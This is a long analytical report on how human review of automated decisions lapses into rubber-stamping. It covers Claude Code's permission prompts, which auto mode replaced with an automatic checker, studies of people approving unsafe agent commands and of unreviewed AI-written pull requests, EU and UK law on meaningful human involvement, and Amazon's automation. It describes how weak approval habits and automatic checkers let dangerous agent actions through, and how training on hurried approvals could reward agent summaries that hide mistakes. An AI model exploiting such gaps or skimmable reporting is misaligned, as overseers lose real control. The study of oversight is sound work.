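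| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions, log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the short description, volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test. However, half of the requests were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to expect trouble, and sessions of about 20 minutes gave them little time to form a habit. The best prompt also took twice as long to answer as the simplest. For someone who answers 100 prompts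 a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to 28 minutes, and many users already avoid prompts to save time.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that experienced Claude Code users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

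The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data differently, saying that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Some increase in interruptions would be expected even if these users were no more watchful, because a user who never sees an approval prompt can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

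Interrupting works well when an agent spends several minutes going in the wrong direction. It does little good against a command that deletes a database in a second, because the command finishes before the user can react. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

### The case for restoring the reviewer

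Anthropic took the testers' poor results as a reason to replace human approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies should instead design agents and jobs so that people can review properly. In their view, supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less prepared she is when it fails.

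They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on these approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that would help users notice a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the software prompt users to record their own judgment before they see the agent's, require explicit verification before a consequential step, or present a finished unit of work for review instead of interrupting at every command. They suggest that employers rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people practice without AI, and plant known errors to find out when someone needs rest or retraining. They also want employers to stop rewarding sheer output and to ensure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from the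 approval. Most use of coding agents doesn't meet that last condition, because the programmer who approves the command is also waiting for the work to be finished.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. They agree that better tools would help but say no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. They also say that nobody has yet shown that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

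The planted-error test supports Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis. It is much less certain that their remedies would work, because they propose a long list without testing it, and Hossain and colleagues' small experiment covers only the design of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing reviewers and planting errors amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike software that makes them think harder. They partly agree with Anthropic, since they also recommend automatic checks that save human attention for the decisions that need it.

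A restored reviewer would be most useful for the 116 commands the checker missed. If she stopped half of them, the combined catch rate would rise from 89.0% to 94.5%, a much larger gain than the testers provided. But she would have to find them among a great many harmless commands the checker also approved.

### Reviewing the code before it is merged

Programmers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when the code is finished. They usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect and discuss before someone merges it into the project. Adobe and Nuro, two of the companies that Anthropic presents as users of auto mode, have their agents produce finished pull requests for people to review. This review can stop bad code, but it can't undo a deletion the agent made while working.

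Many code changes by AI agents get no recorded review from a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no review of any kind for 61% of the pull requests, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. The true share reviewed by a person may be higher, because a developer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

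The type of project explains much of this. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of those written by people. But about a quarter of these reviewers' comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes.

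Human review of agents' code also seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as an author checking her own work.

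Individual reviewers may be getting less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

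However, the agents may have been getting better. Their makers updated all of them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers take this as a sign of habit, but better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval, so these reviewers were far from approving 97% of everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same trend, but it uses the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

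Other studies suggest that people still put effort into these reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 68% of the changes that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. The gap doesn't prove that human review improved the code, because people may prefer to review changes they already expect to merge.

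Developers who review an agent's code carefully often approve its actions without a close look. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve.

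Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts and didn't intend their sample to be representative. But 69% of the respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions, so the others might have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

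## How the law tells real review from a signature

Anthropic could replace its permission prompts with software because no law required a programmer to approve each command. A European bank or employer has less freedom, because letting software alone decide on a loan or a job creates legal duties that the organization can avoid by involving a person. This gives it a reason to keep a reviewer even if she never changes anything, so courts and regulators have had to work out when her approval counts as human involvement.

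### Article 22 and the incentive to add a person

The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains that "solely" means without meaningful human involvement. Software may still decide alone if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. But an organization that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

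An organization avoids these duties if a person is meaningfully involved from the start. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year. An employee who spent ten seconds confirming each refusal would finish in about 28 hours, probably far less time than it would take to hear objections from even a few hundred applicants. If her confirmation counted as human involvement, Article 22 would give banks a reason to employ nominal reviewers.

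In guidelines revised in 2018 and quoted in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organization can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

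### What regulators ask about the reviewer

The AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, turns these requirements into a checklist of conditions. The GDPR didn't apply to the organizations in the table in the cases described earlier, but each case illustrates a missing condition.

| What the reviewer needs | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Australia's aged-care assessors had to accept the algorithm's funding level |
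| Freedom from pressure to agree | UnitedHealth's coordinators had a target tied to the software's prediction |
| The necessary information | Michigan's staff saw averaged wages that made honest claims look false |
| Enough time | Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial |

The AEPD also wants reviewers to understand both the subject and the software. To illustrate the need for time, it gives the example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. She would have to read and analyze 21 pages a minute, which is impossible even if her job description makes her responsible for the review.

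A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still not review. Utah's judges had the authority to refuse a warrant, the training to assess it and no boss who punished refusals, yet some signed warrants in under a minute. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding standard in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), defining effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To show such an impact, an organization would need something close to a catch rate.

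Regulators haven't required planted-error tests. The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged in a March 2025 draft, reproduced in PPC Land's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Its July 2025 guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override and continuous monitoring with measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. But override rates wouldn't distinguish the careless Office A from the careful Office B in the imaginary example, because their rates were almost the same. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) comes closer to a useful test, recommending that reviewers practice on known failures. If an organization recorded how many of these failures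 each reviewer caught, it would have a rough planted-error test.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company that only supplies a score can argue that somebody else made the decision. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to disclose the details and said that the bank had made the decision.

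The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a formula it had never seen and SCHUFA, which could, denied having made a decision.

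After this ruling, a bank employee's signature doesn't settle who made the decision. A court has to look at how much the score determined the result. The Court of Justice set no threshold, so the answer depends largely on the facts. American mortgage lenders approved about 40% of the applicants whom their software hadn't recommended, so it would be hard to argue that a negative recommendation was in effect the decision. The argument would be easier to make about a lender that almost never departs from the score. But a lender might study every file and still agree, because the score is very good. The ruling protects applicants better than a rule about signatures would, but a court applying it can't reliably tell careful agreement from habit.

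### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The best-known ruling on nominal review concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. At the original trial, Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion and that its "Operational Risk team" made the decision (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned its ruling on that point in April 2023.

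According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to examine facts besides the software's findings. The judges found that, for three of the drivers, this review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

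The court had no time logs and no measure of how many false accusations the team caught, so it relied on what Uber failed to show. Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team talked to a driver after a warning and only then decided. The drivers had no access to the team's work, so they could hardly have won if they had been required to prove that its review was empty.

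The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the driver has a chance to explain himself, but an employee can listen and then simply confirm what the software found. A company that wanted to protect itself with little effort might add a short call to every case.

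The interview also affected what the driver could find out. The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an algorithm's logic only if the decision was solely automated. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticizes this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's regulator had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a reviewer can avoid the duty to explain its software, along with the other duties. The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025).

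Uber still didn't give two of the successful drivers a proper explanation. In October 2023 a judge found that it owed them €584,000, at €4,000 for each day of delay. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

### British employers and their "red" candidates

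Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) now defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's data protection changes, including this one, took effect by February 5, 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) sets out a parallel rule for the police, which requires anyone judging human involvement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

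The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify, so an organization now loses less by admitting that nobody reviewed a case. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organization that lets software decide must inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also lets a government minister declare by regulation that particular kinds of review do or don't count as meaningful, so a future minister could approve a weak form of review.

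The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers saw the scores and selected the candidates. But the managers often spent little time on low scorers. In the ICO's example, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager studies the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a manager submitted them.

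Suppose 500 people apply and the software marks 350 of them red. The manager might spend an hour on the best 50 and a minute on all the reds together. Her judgment would affect who got the job, but the 350 would get no real review. The ICO therefore insists on meaningful human involvement for every candidate. Employers who can't provide it may let the software decide and apply the legal safeguards instead. That is more honest than pretending to review everyone, but rejected candidates then have to ask for human review themselves.

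### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act directly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 14 also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

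The duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems in the listed high-risk uses. High-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that people must catch. It mainly requires conditions that would let a reviewer resist automation bias, and awareness may not help her much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, programmers who knew of security or privacy problems with AI agents were more likely than others to approve actions without looking closely. Soares (2026), in *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, points out that a name, an approval and a timestamp prove only that somebody took part. An organization with perfect records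 of this kind may struggle to show a court more than Uber did.

### Lawyers who sign debt-collection suits

American courts dealt with nominal review long before AI. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors to mislead people, including by falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled against a lawyer who had let a collection agency put a copy of his signature on mass-produced letters when he hadn't looked at the debtors' files. Other courts developed this into a rule that a lawyer must be meaningfully involved before putting his name to a collection letter or lawsuit.

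*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* concerned a New Jersey law firm that used software and support staff to prepare its lawsuits. One of its lawyers approved the complaint against Bock after about four seconds. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the firm had misled Bock, because a signed complaint implies that a lawyer has reviewed the case and formed a professional judgment. In 2016 an appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether four seconds was enough, so that the judge could consider whether Bock had suffered the concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires. In 2017 the judge found that he had.

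The federal consumer finance regulator also took action against the firm in 2016, saying that the firm's lawyers had sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. The firm agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. The regulator later proposed to spell out what a lawyer has to do before suing, but left this out of its final rule in 2020.

The American rule treats the signature as a statement that can be false. A debtor has to prove only that the lawyer's name misled him about the review, not that he owed nothing. The 1977 law covers only debt collection, though a similar rule would seem to suit Cigna's letters, which carried the signature of a doctor who had spent about a second on the claim. The newer state laws on insurance denials regulate how the doctor decides, rather than whether the signature is misleading.

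### Green's case against relying on oversight

Courts that check whether a signature reflects real review assume that a proper review would have protected people. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts this. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made by software alone, and compared the oversight they call for with research on what people can do.

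Green concludes that people mostly can't oversee algorithms in the ways these policies require. He argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. An agency that couldn't justify letting software decide alone can adopt the same software if a clerk approves its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk.

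The cases support him only in part. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they reviewed, and testers stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands shown to them. But hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and trade creditors did better when they could depart from their model. These results suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms, but that nobody should assume they can in a particular office without testing it.

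Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, puts the burden of proof on the agency before it uses an algorithm:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provides evidence that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer.
2. The agency publishes the justification and waits for democratic public review and approval.

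Australia's aged-care algorithm, which nobody trialled before its launch, would have had trouble passing. For an agency that wanted to rely on human review, a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors would be good evidence.

The public body might approve agencies' reports as casually as a clerk approves files. But it would examine only one system at a time instead of thousands of cases, and it could ask for more evidence. Its approval might also go out of date. The EDPS wants organizations to reassess human oversight whenever they update the software, because a change can make reviewers' training obsolete. Green's proposal also covers only governments, so insurers, lenders and employers would need something similar.

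### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known account of how the operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the control panel had misled them, because an indicator light showed that a valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed.

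The argument applies especially to nominal reviewers, whose signatures suggest control that they may never have had. Early reports on the Minab school strike blamed "human error" by people who had worked from a database that others had let go out of date. But review can also shield the reviewer, as Albright's work suggests that a recommendation protected Kentucky's judges from blame. A judge can cite the recommendation as a reason for leniency, a defense that a junior employee may not have.

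Defenders of human review can answer that a named person makes appeals and legal liability possible, because a rejected applicant can ask her for an explanation and a court can question her under oath. This is a good reason to name someone responsible, but that person needn't be the clerk who approves the file. Under the GDPR, the organization is liable, and in the Amsterdam case Uber had to pay, not the employees in Kraków. An appeal needs someone who can change the result, and British law requires this even when software made the original decision. The clerk's signature adds little to an appeal or a liability claim unless she can report what she saw and why she agreed.

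Courts don't have to accept the signature, as the rulings on Uber and Pressler & Pressler show. That protects people who sue and can obtain the evidence. Most of those affected never do, and the organization may keep its reviewer for years before anyone asks what she does. Elish's warning therefore applies most strongly where no court examines the review closely, such as in an internal disciplinary case or a press statement after an accident. To address this, the EDPS tells organizations in its checklist to respond to failures with "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

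### Penalties since 2025

The largest recent penalty under Article 22 was for having no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

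According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the decision covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low ratings. The summary doesn't mention permanent closures for fraud, the kind the Kraków team signed. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said of the blocks, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Under the authority's guidance, a quick look wouldn't have been enough.

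No regulator appears to have fined an organization since 2025 because its reviewers merely signed off on automated decisions. Hamburg's regulator fined a company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals. The ICO found rubber-stamping among British employers and told them to change their processes or apply the safeguards. It is much easier to prove that a reviewer was missing than that one was inattentive, so a company that fears a fine still has some reason to add a signature.

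In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which software may decide, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Companies that meet the conditions would have less reason to keep human reviewers, whether nominal or real.

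## Whether judgment lapses before the review is abolished

A company with no legal duty to keep a reviewer can abolish the review whenever it likes. Amazon did this for many of the decisions made by the people who stocked its online store, and some of those people have described how it happened.

### Amazon's vendor managers

Vendor managers at Amazon bought goods from particular brands. A manager who handled Tide, for example, worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Amazon lost sales if she ordered too little and had to hold a clearance sale if she ordered too much.

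In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, led a team that tried to forecast demand with software. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers, but failed on those among Amazon's 20 million that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula on the previous year's orders and compared the results with what Amazon's staff had done, so Amazon knew something about how well the software did against its buyers before relying on it.

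When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them on managers' screens as advice. At first managers could easily override them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report. For example, a manager could order more than the forecast if a brand was about to advertise a product heavily. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior leaders set high targets for the share of retail staff's actions that the software should complete alone. Managers now had to justify overrides, and some needed approval from the executive in charge of the product category. In about 2016 Amazon also stopped having managers negotiate "lightning deals", its short sales on popular products. Brands entered their offers in a portal, and software determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy.

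Amazon hasn't published override rates for these years, but they almost certainly fell. Bloomberg's sources attributed this to improving forecasts and a push to automate that made managers reluctant to override them. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, agreed that the software was "a better model". But she still spent much of her time before a big holiday working out what to buy, until management began taking that decision away.

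The managers' judgment did lose its effect in stages, but mainly because Amazon pushed it out. The company's leaders were already considering automation in 2012, before the managers had any forecasts they could become careless with. At a meeting about the targets, one employee asked whether he and his colleagues were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, and the presenter eventually conceded that the program would reduce human involvement.

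The managers who stayed now audit the software, looking for mistakes in the data behind a forecast instead of deciding how much to order, according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. When the system failed to produce forecasts for items as basic as white socks, Herbrich ordered a review, which found 58,000 color categories, many of them due to odd spellings. Staff standardized the colors and the forecasts came back. A missing forecast for white socks is obvious, but staff might not notice that a forecast for an obscure lamp was a third too low. Herbrich said that a manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, though Amazon said he meant these numbers only as an example. A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week reviewing 10,000 products would have about 14 seconds for each.

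Kantrowitz (2022), in *What Happened To Amazon's Employees After AI Automated Their Work*, concluded that Amazon moved people into new roles instead of firing them en masse. Many became product or program managers, who develop new products and services. One former vendor manager knew of teams that had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years. Amazon also says it aims to reassign people, not eliminate jobs. However, Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018, and according to Fortune (2026), the company later cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds a few months apart. These later cuts came a decade after the automation program began and may be unrelated to it.

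### The cases side by side

An organization whose review has lapsed can abolish it, repair it, withdraw the software, or keep the review because law or liability makes the signature useful. The table also includes organizations that abolished a review without any known lapse and some where review never lapsed.

| Case | Did review lapse, and when? | Main evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
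| Claude Code's permission prompts | Largely, by mid-2026 | Planted-error test | Anthropic abolished them as the default |
| Amazon's vendor managers | Management restricted it from about 2015 | Former employees | Software took over much of the work |
| Cigna's bulk denials | Nominal from the start | Internal documents | Signature persists; many states require a doctor |
| UnitedHealth's nursing-home reviews | Disputed | Staff accounts, internal targets | Review persists; Medicare requires a clinician |
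| New Jersey debt-collection lawyers | Yes, before the 2014 ruling | A four-second approval | Regulator penalized the firm; lawyers must still sign |
| Utah search warrants | Often hasty; similar speed elsewhere in the 1980s | Time logs | Review persists; the police need a judge |
| Targets in Gaza | About two weeks into the war, by officers' accounts | Testimony, which the army disputes | Approval step persists |
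| Minab school strike | Failed for this target; wider lapse unproven | Anonymous officials | Approval persists; military revised the software |
| Uber's team in Kraków | Symbolic for three drivers | Court's findings | Court treated the decisions as automated |
| British "red" job candidates | Yes, for low scorers | Regulator's talks with employers | Regulator told employers to repair it or apply safeguards |
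| Pull requests by AI agents | Over half had no human review in mid-2025 | GitHub records | Human review became more common |
| Polish job centers | Unknown; rules hindered changes | Rules and interviews | Software went out of use in 2019 |
| Spain's VioGén | Unknown | Officers kept 95% of risk levels | Government overhauled the software |
| Michigan fraud findings; Robodebt | No sign of a lapse beforehand | No test of the earlier reviews | Abolition came first; Michigan later restored staff |
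| Australian aged care | No | Assessors' complaints | Government abolished overrides before launch |
| Car lender's underwriters | No | Randomized comparison | Lender launched automated underwriting |
| Mortgage underwriters; bail judges | No | Frequent departures from the software | Review continues |
| Allegheny County hotline; trade creditors | No | Responses to wrong scores; a randomized experiment | Staff kept their discretion |

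Claude Code is the only clear case in which a lapse in judgment led to the review being abolished. Amazon restricted overrides as part of its plan to automate. Australia's aged-care system and the car lender are the best counterexamples, because people there were still using their judgment when the organization took decisions away from them. Michigan and Robodebt are weaker counterexamples, because nobody measured how well staff had checked cases before the change.

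None of the cases clearly shows an organization withdrawing software because its reviewers had stopped checking. Poland comes closest, but we don't know whether the clerks there had stopped checking. The special operations troops in Somalia disconnected Maven because they had judged its output useless. Withdrawal may depend on reviewers like them, since people who approve everything give their superiors no reason to think anything is wrong.

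Organizations usually repair their review processes after a visible failure or pressure from a regulator. After outages on its retail site in 2026, Amazon told engineers that AI-assisted code changes would get more scrutiny, and it promised "controlled friction" for the most critical systems in a company note, Fortune reported. It isn't clear whether earlier reviews had lapsed or had been too light. Extra checks slow engineers down, so a long period without outages could persuade managers that the checks are no longer necessary.

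### How a low override rate becomes an argument

A manager who wants to cut costs can check the system's log for how many hours review took and how many results it changed. At 90 seconds per case, the imaginary Offices A and B would each spend 250 hours reviewing 10,000 cases, which would cost each office $10,000 at $40 an hour. Office A's careless reviewers change 69 results and Office B's careful ones change 59, so the manager might call both reviews a waste.

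The manager can't tell from the log whether he is right. Office A's review catches 20 errors at a cost of $500 each, and Office B's catches nine at about $1,100 each. Leaving aside correct results that reviewers reject by mistake, both reviews are worth their cost if a typical error does $5,000 of harm, and neither is if it does $100. But the manager may count only the harm to his own organization, and not the harm to a family that wrongly loses a benefit.

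Anthropic made a version of this argument about Claude Code's prompts and, unlike the imaginary manager, had a planted-error test to support it. For some users, abolishing the prompts even added a check, because auto mode sets aside the broadest standing rules they had written to avoid prompts, and the automatic checker now examines commands that nobody had examined before.

The argument is much weaker when managers have pushed the override rate down themselves. Amazon set targets for the share of actions completed without human involvement. A rising share would have shown that staff were meeting the targets, which is no evidence that their judgment had become worthless.

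### When reviewers override too much

Managers can also use a high override rate as a reason to restrict human judgment. In 2026 Amazon was testing software that recommends where warehouse employees should work. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* summarizes internal documents and messages about the software that Business Insider obtained. Some warehouse managers ignored the recommendations, used loopholes to add staff hours, and asked their superiors to switch the controls off. They complained that the software took people away from urgent work and didn't account for individual employees' strengths.

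IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller summary from a Chinese technology site, reports that Amazon expected the systems to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One internal document said optimized recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. Another listed enforcement as the ultimate goal for 2026. Amazon said the report's central premise was incorrect. It said that it was running a pilot at a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that one of the documents recorded isolated observations from an early stage.

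The documents also argued that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly true, because a manager who keeps ten extra people never learns how the shift would have gone without them. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with shifts where managers could still override them. If it enforced them everywhere, it would have no such shifts to compare against.

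Each manager wanted enough people in his own area, which may have hurt the warehouse as a whole. But the managers were clearly still using their judgment, and the documents present that judgment as the obstacle. Australian officials also restricted their assessors because the assessors' judgment affected the results, and the officials thought it did so too unevenly.

### Why a nominal review can last for years

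Once a review has become nominal, it may cost too little to be worth abolishing. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Even at $200 an hour, their time would have cost $20,000, or about seven cents per denial. Dropping the signatures would have saved Cigna only that amount and broken the law in many states. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target also costs his army very little, and his approval lets the army say that a person made the decision.

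The case for abolition is therefore strongest when reviewers have stopped catching errors but the review still slows work. Claude Code's permission prompts fit this description, since a user could click "approve" in a moment but the agent had to wait until she did. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

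### Releasing the reviewer on purpose

An organization can also plan from the start to reduce human review as its software proves reliable. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly senior architects and technical leads, in March and April 2026. Nearly all described human approval as the current default. Many expected to move to monitoring, in which a person watches the system and steps in only in exceptional cases. A consultant on underwater robots for energy companies wanted people to approve everything at first, and wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

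If this works, reviewers pay attention until the evidence shows that they are no longer needed, and the organization abolishes review before their judgment lapses. But that evidence may come from the reviews themselves. Suppose 300 outputs pass review without a correction. If the reviewers would have caught every error, the system's error rate is very probably below 1%. If they would have caught only one error in ten, the error rate could be nearly 10% with the same record. Careless reviewers can make a system look ready to run without them, unless someone also tests it independently.

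The consultant described a team that gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled trials. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. Because it was in a controlled test environment, the mistake cost much less than it might have at sea.

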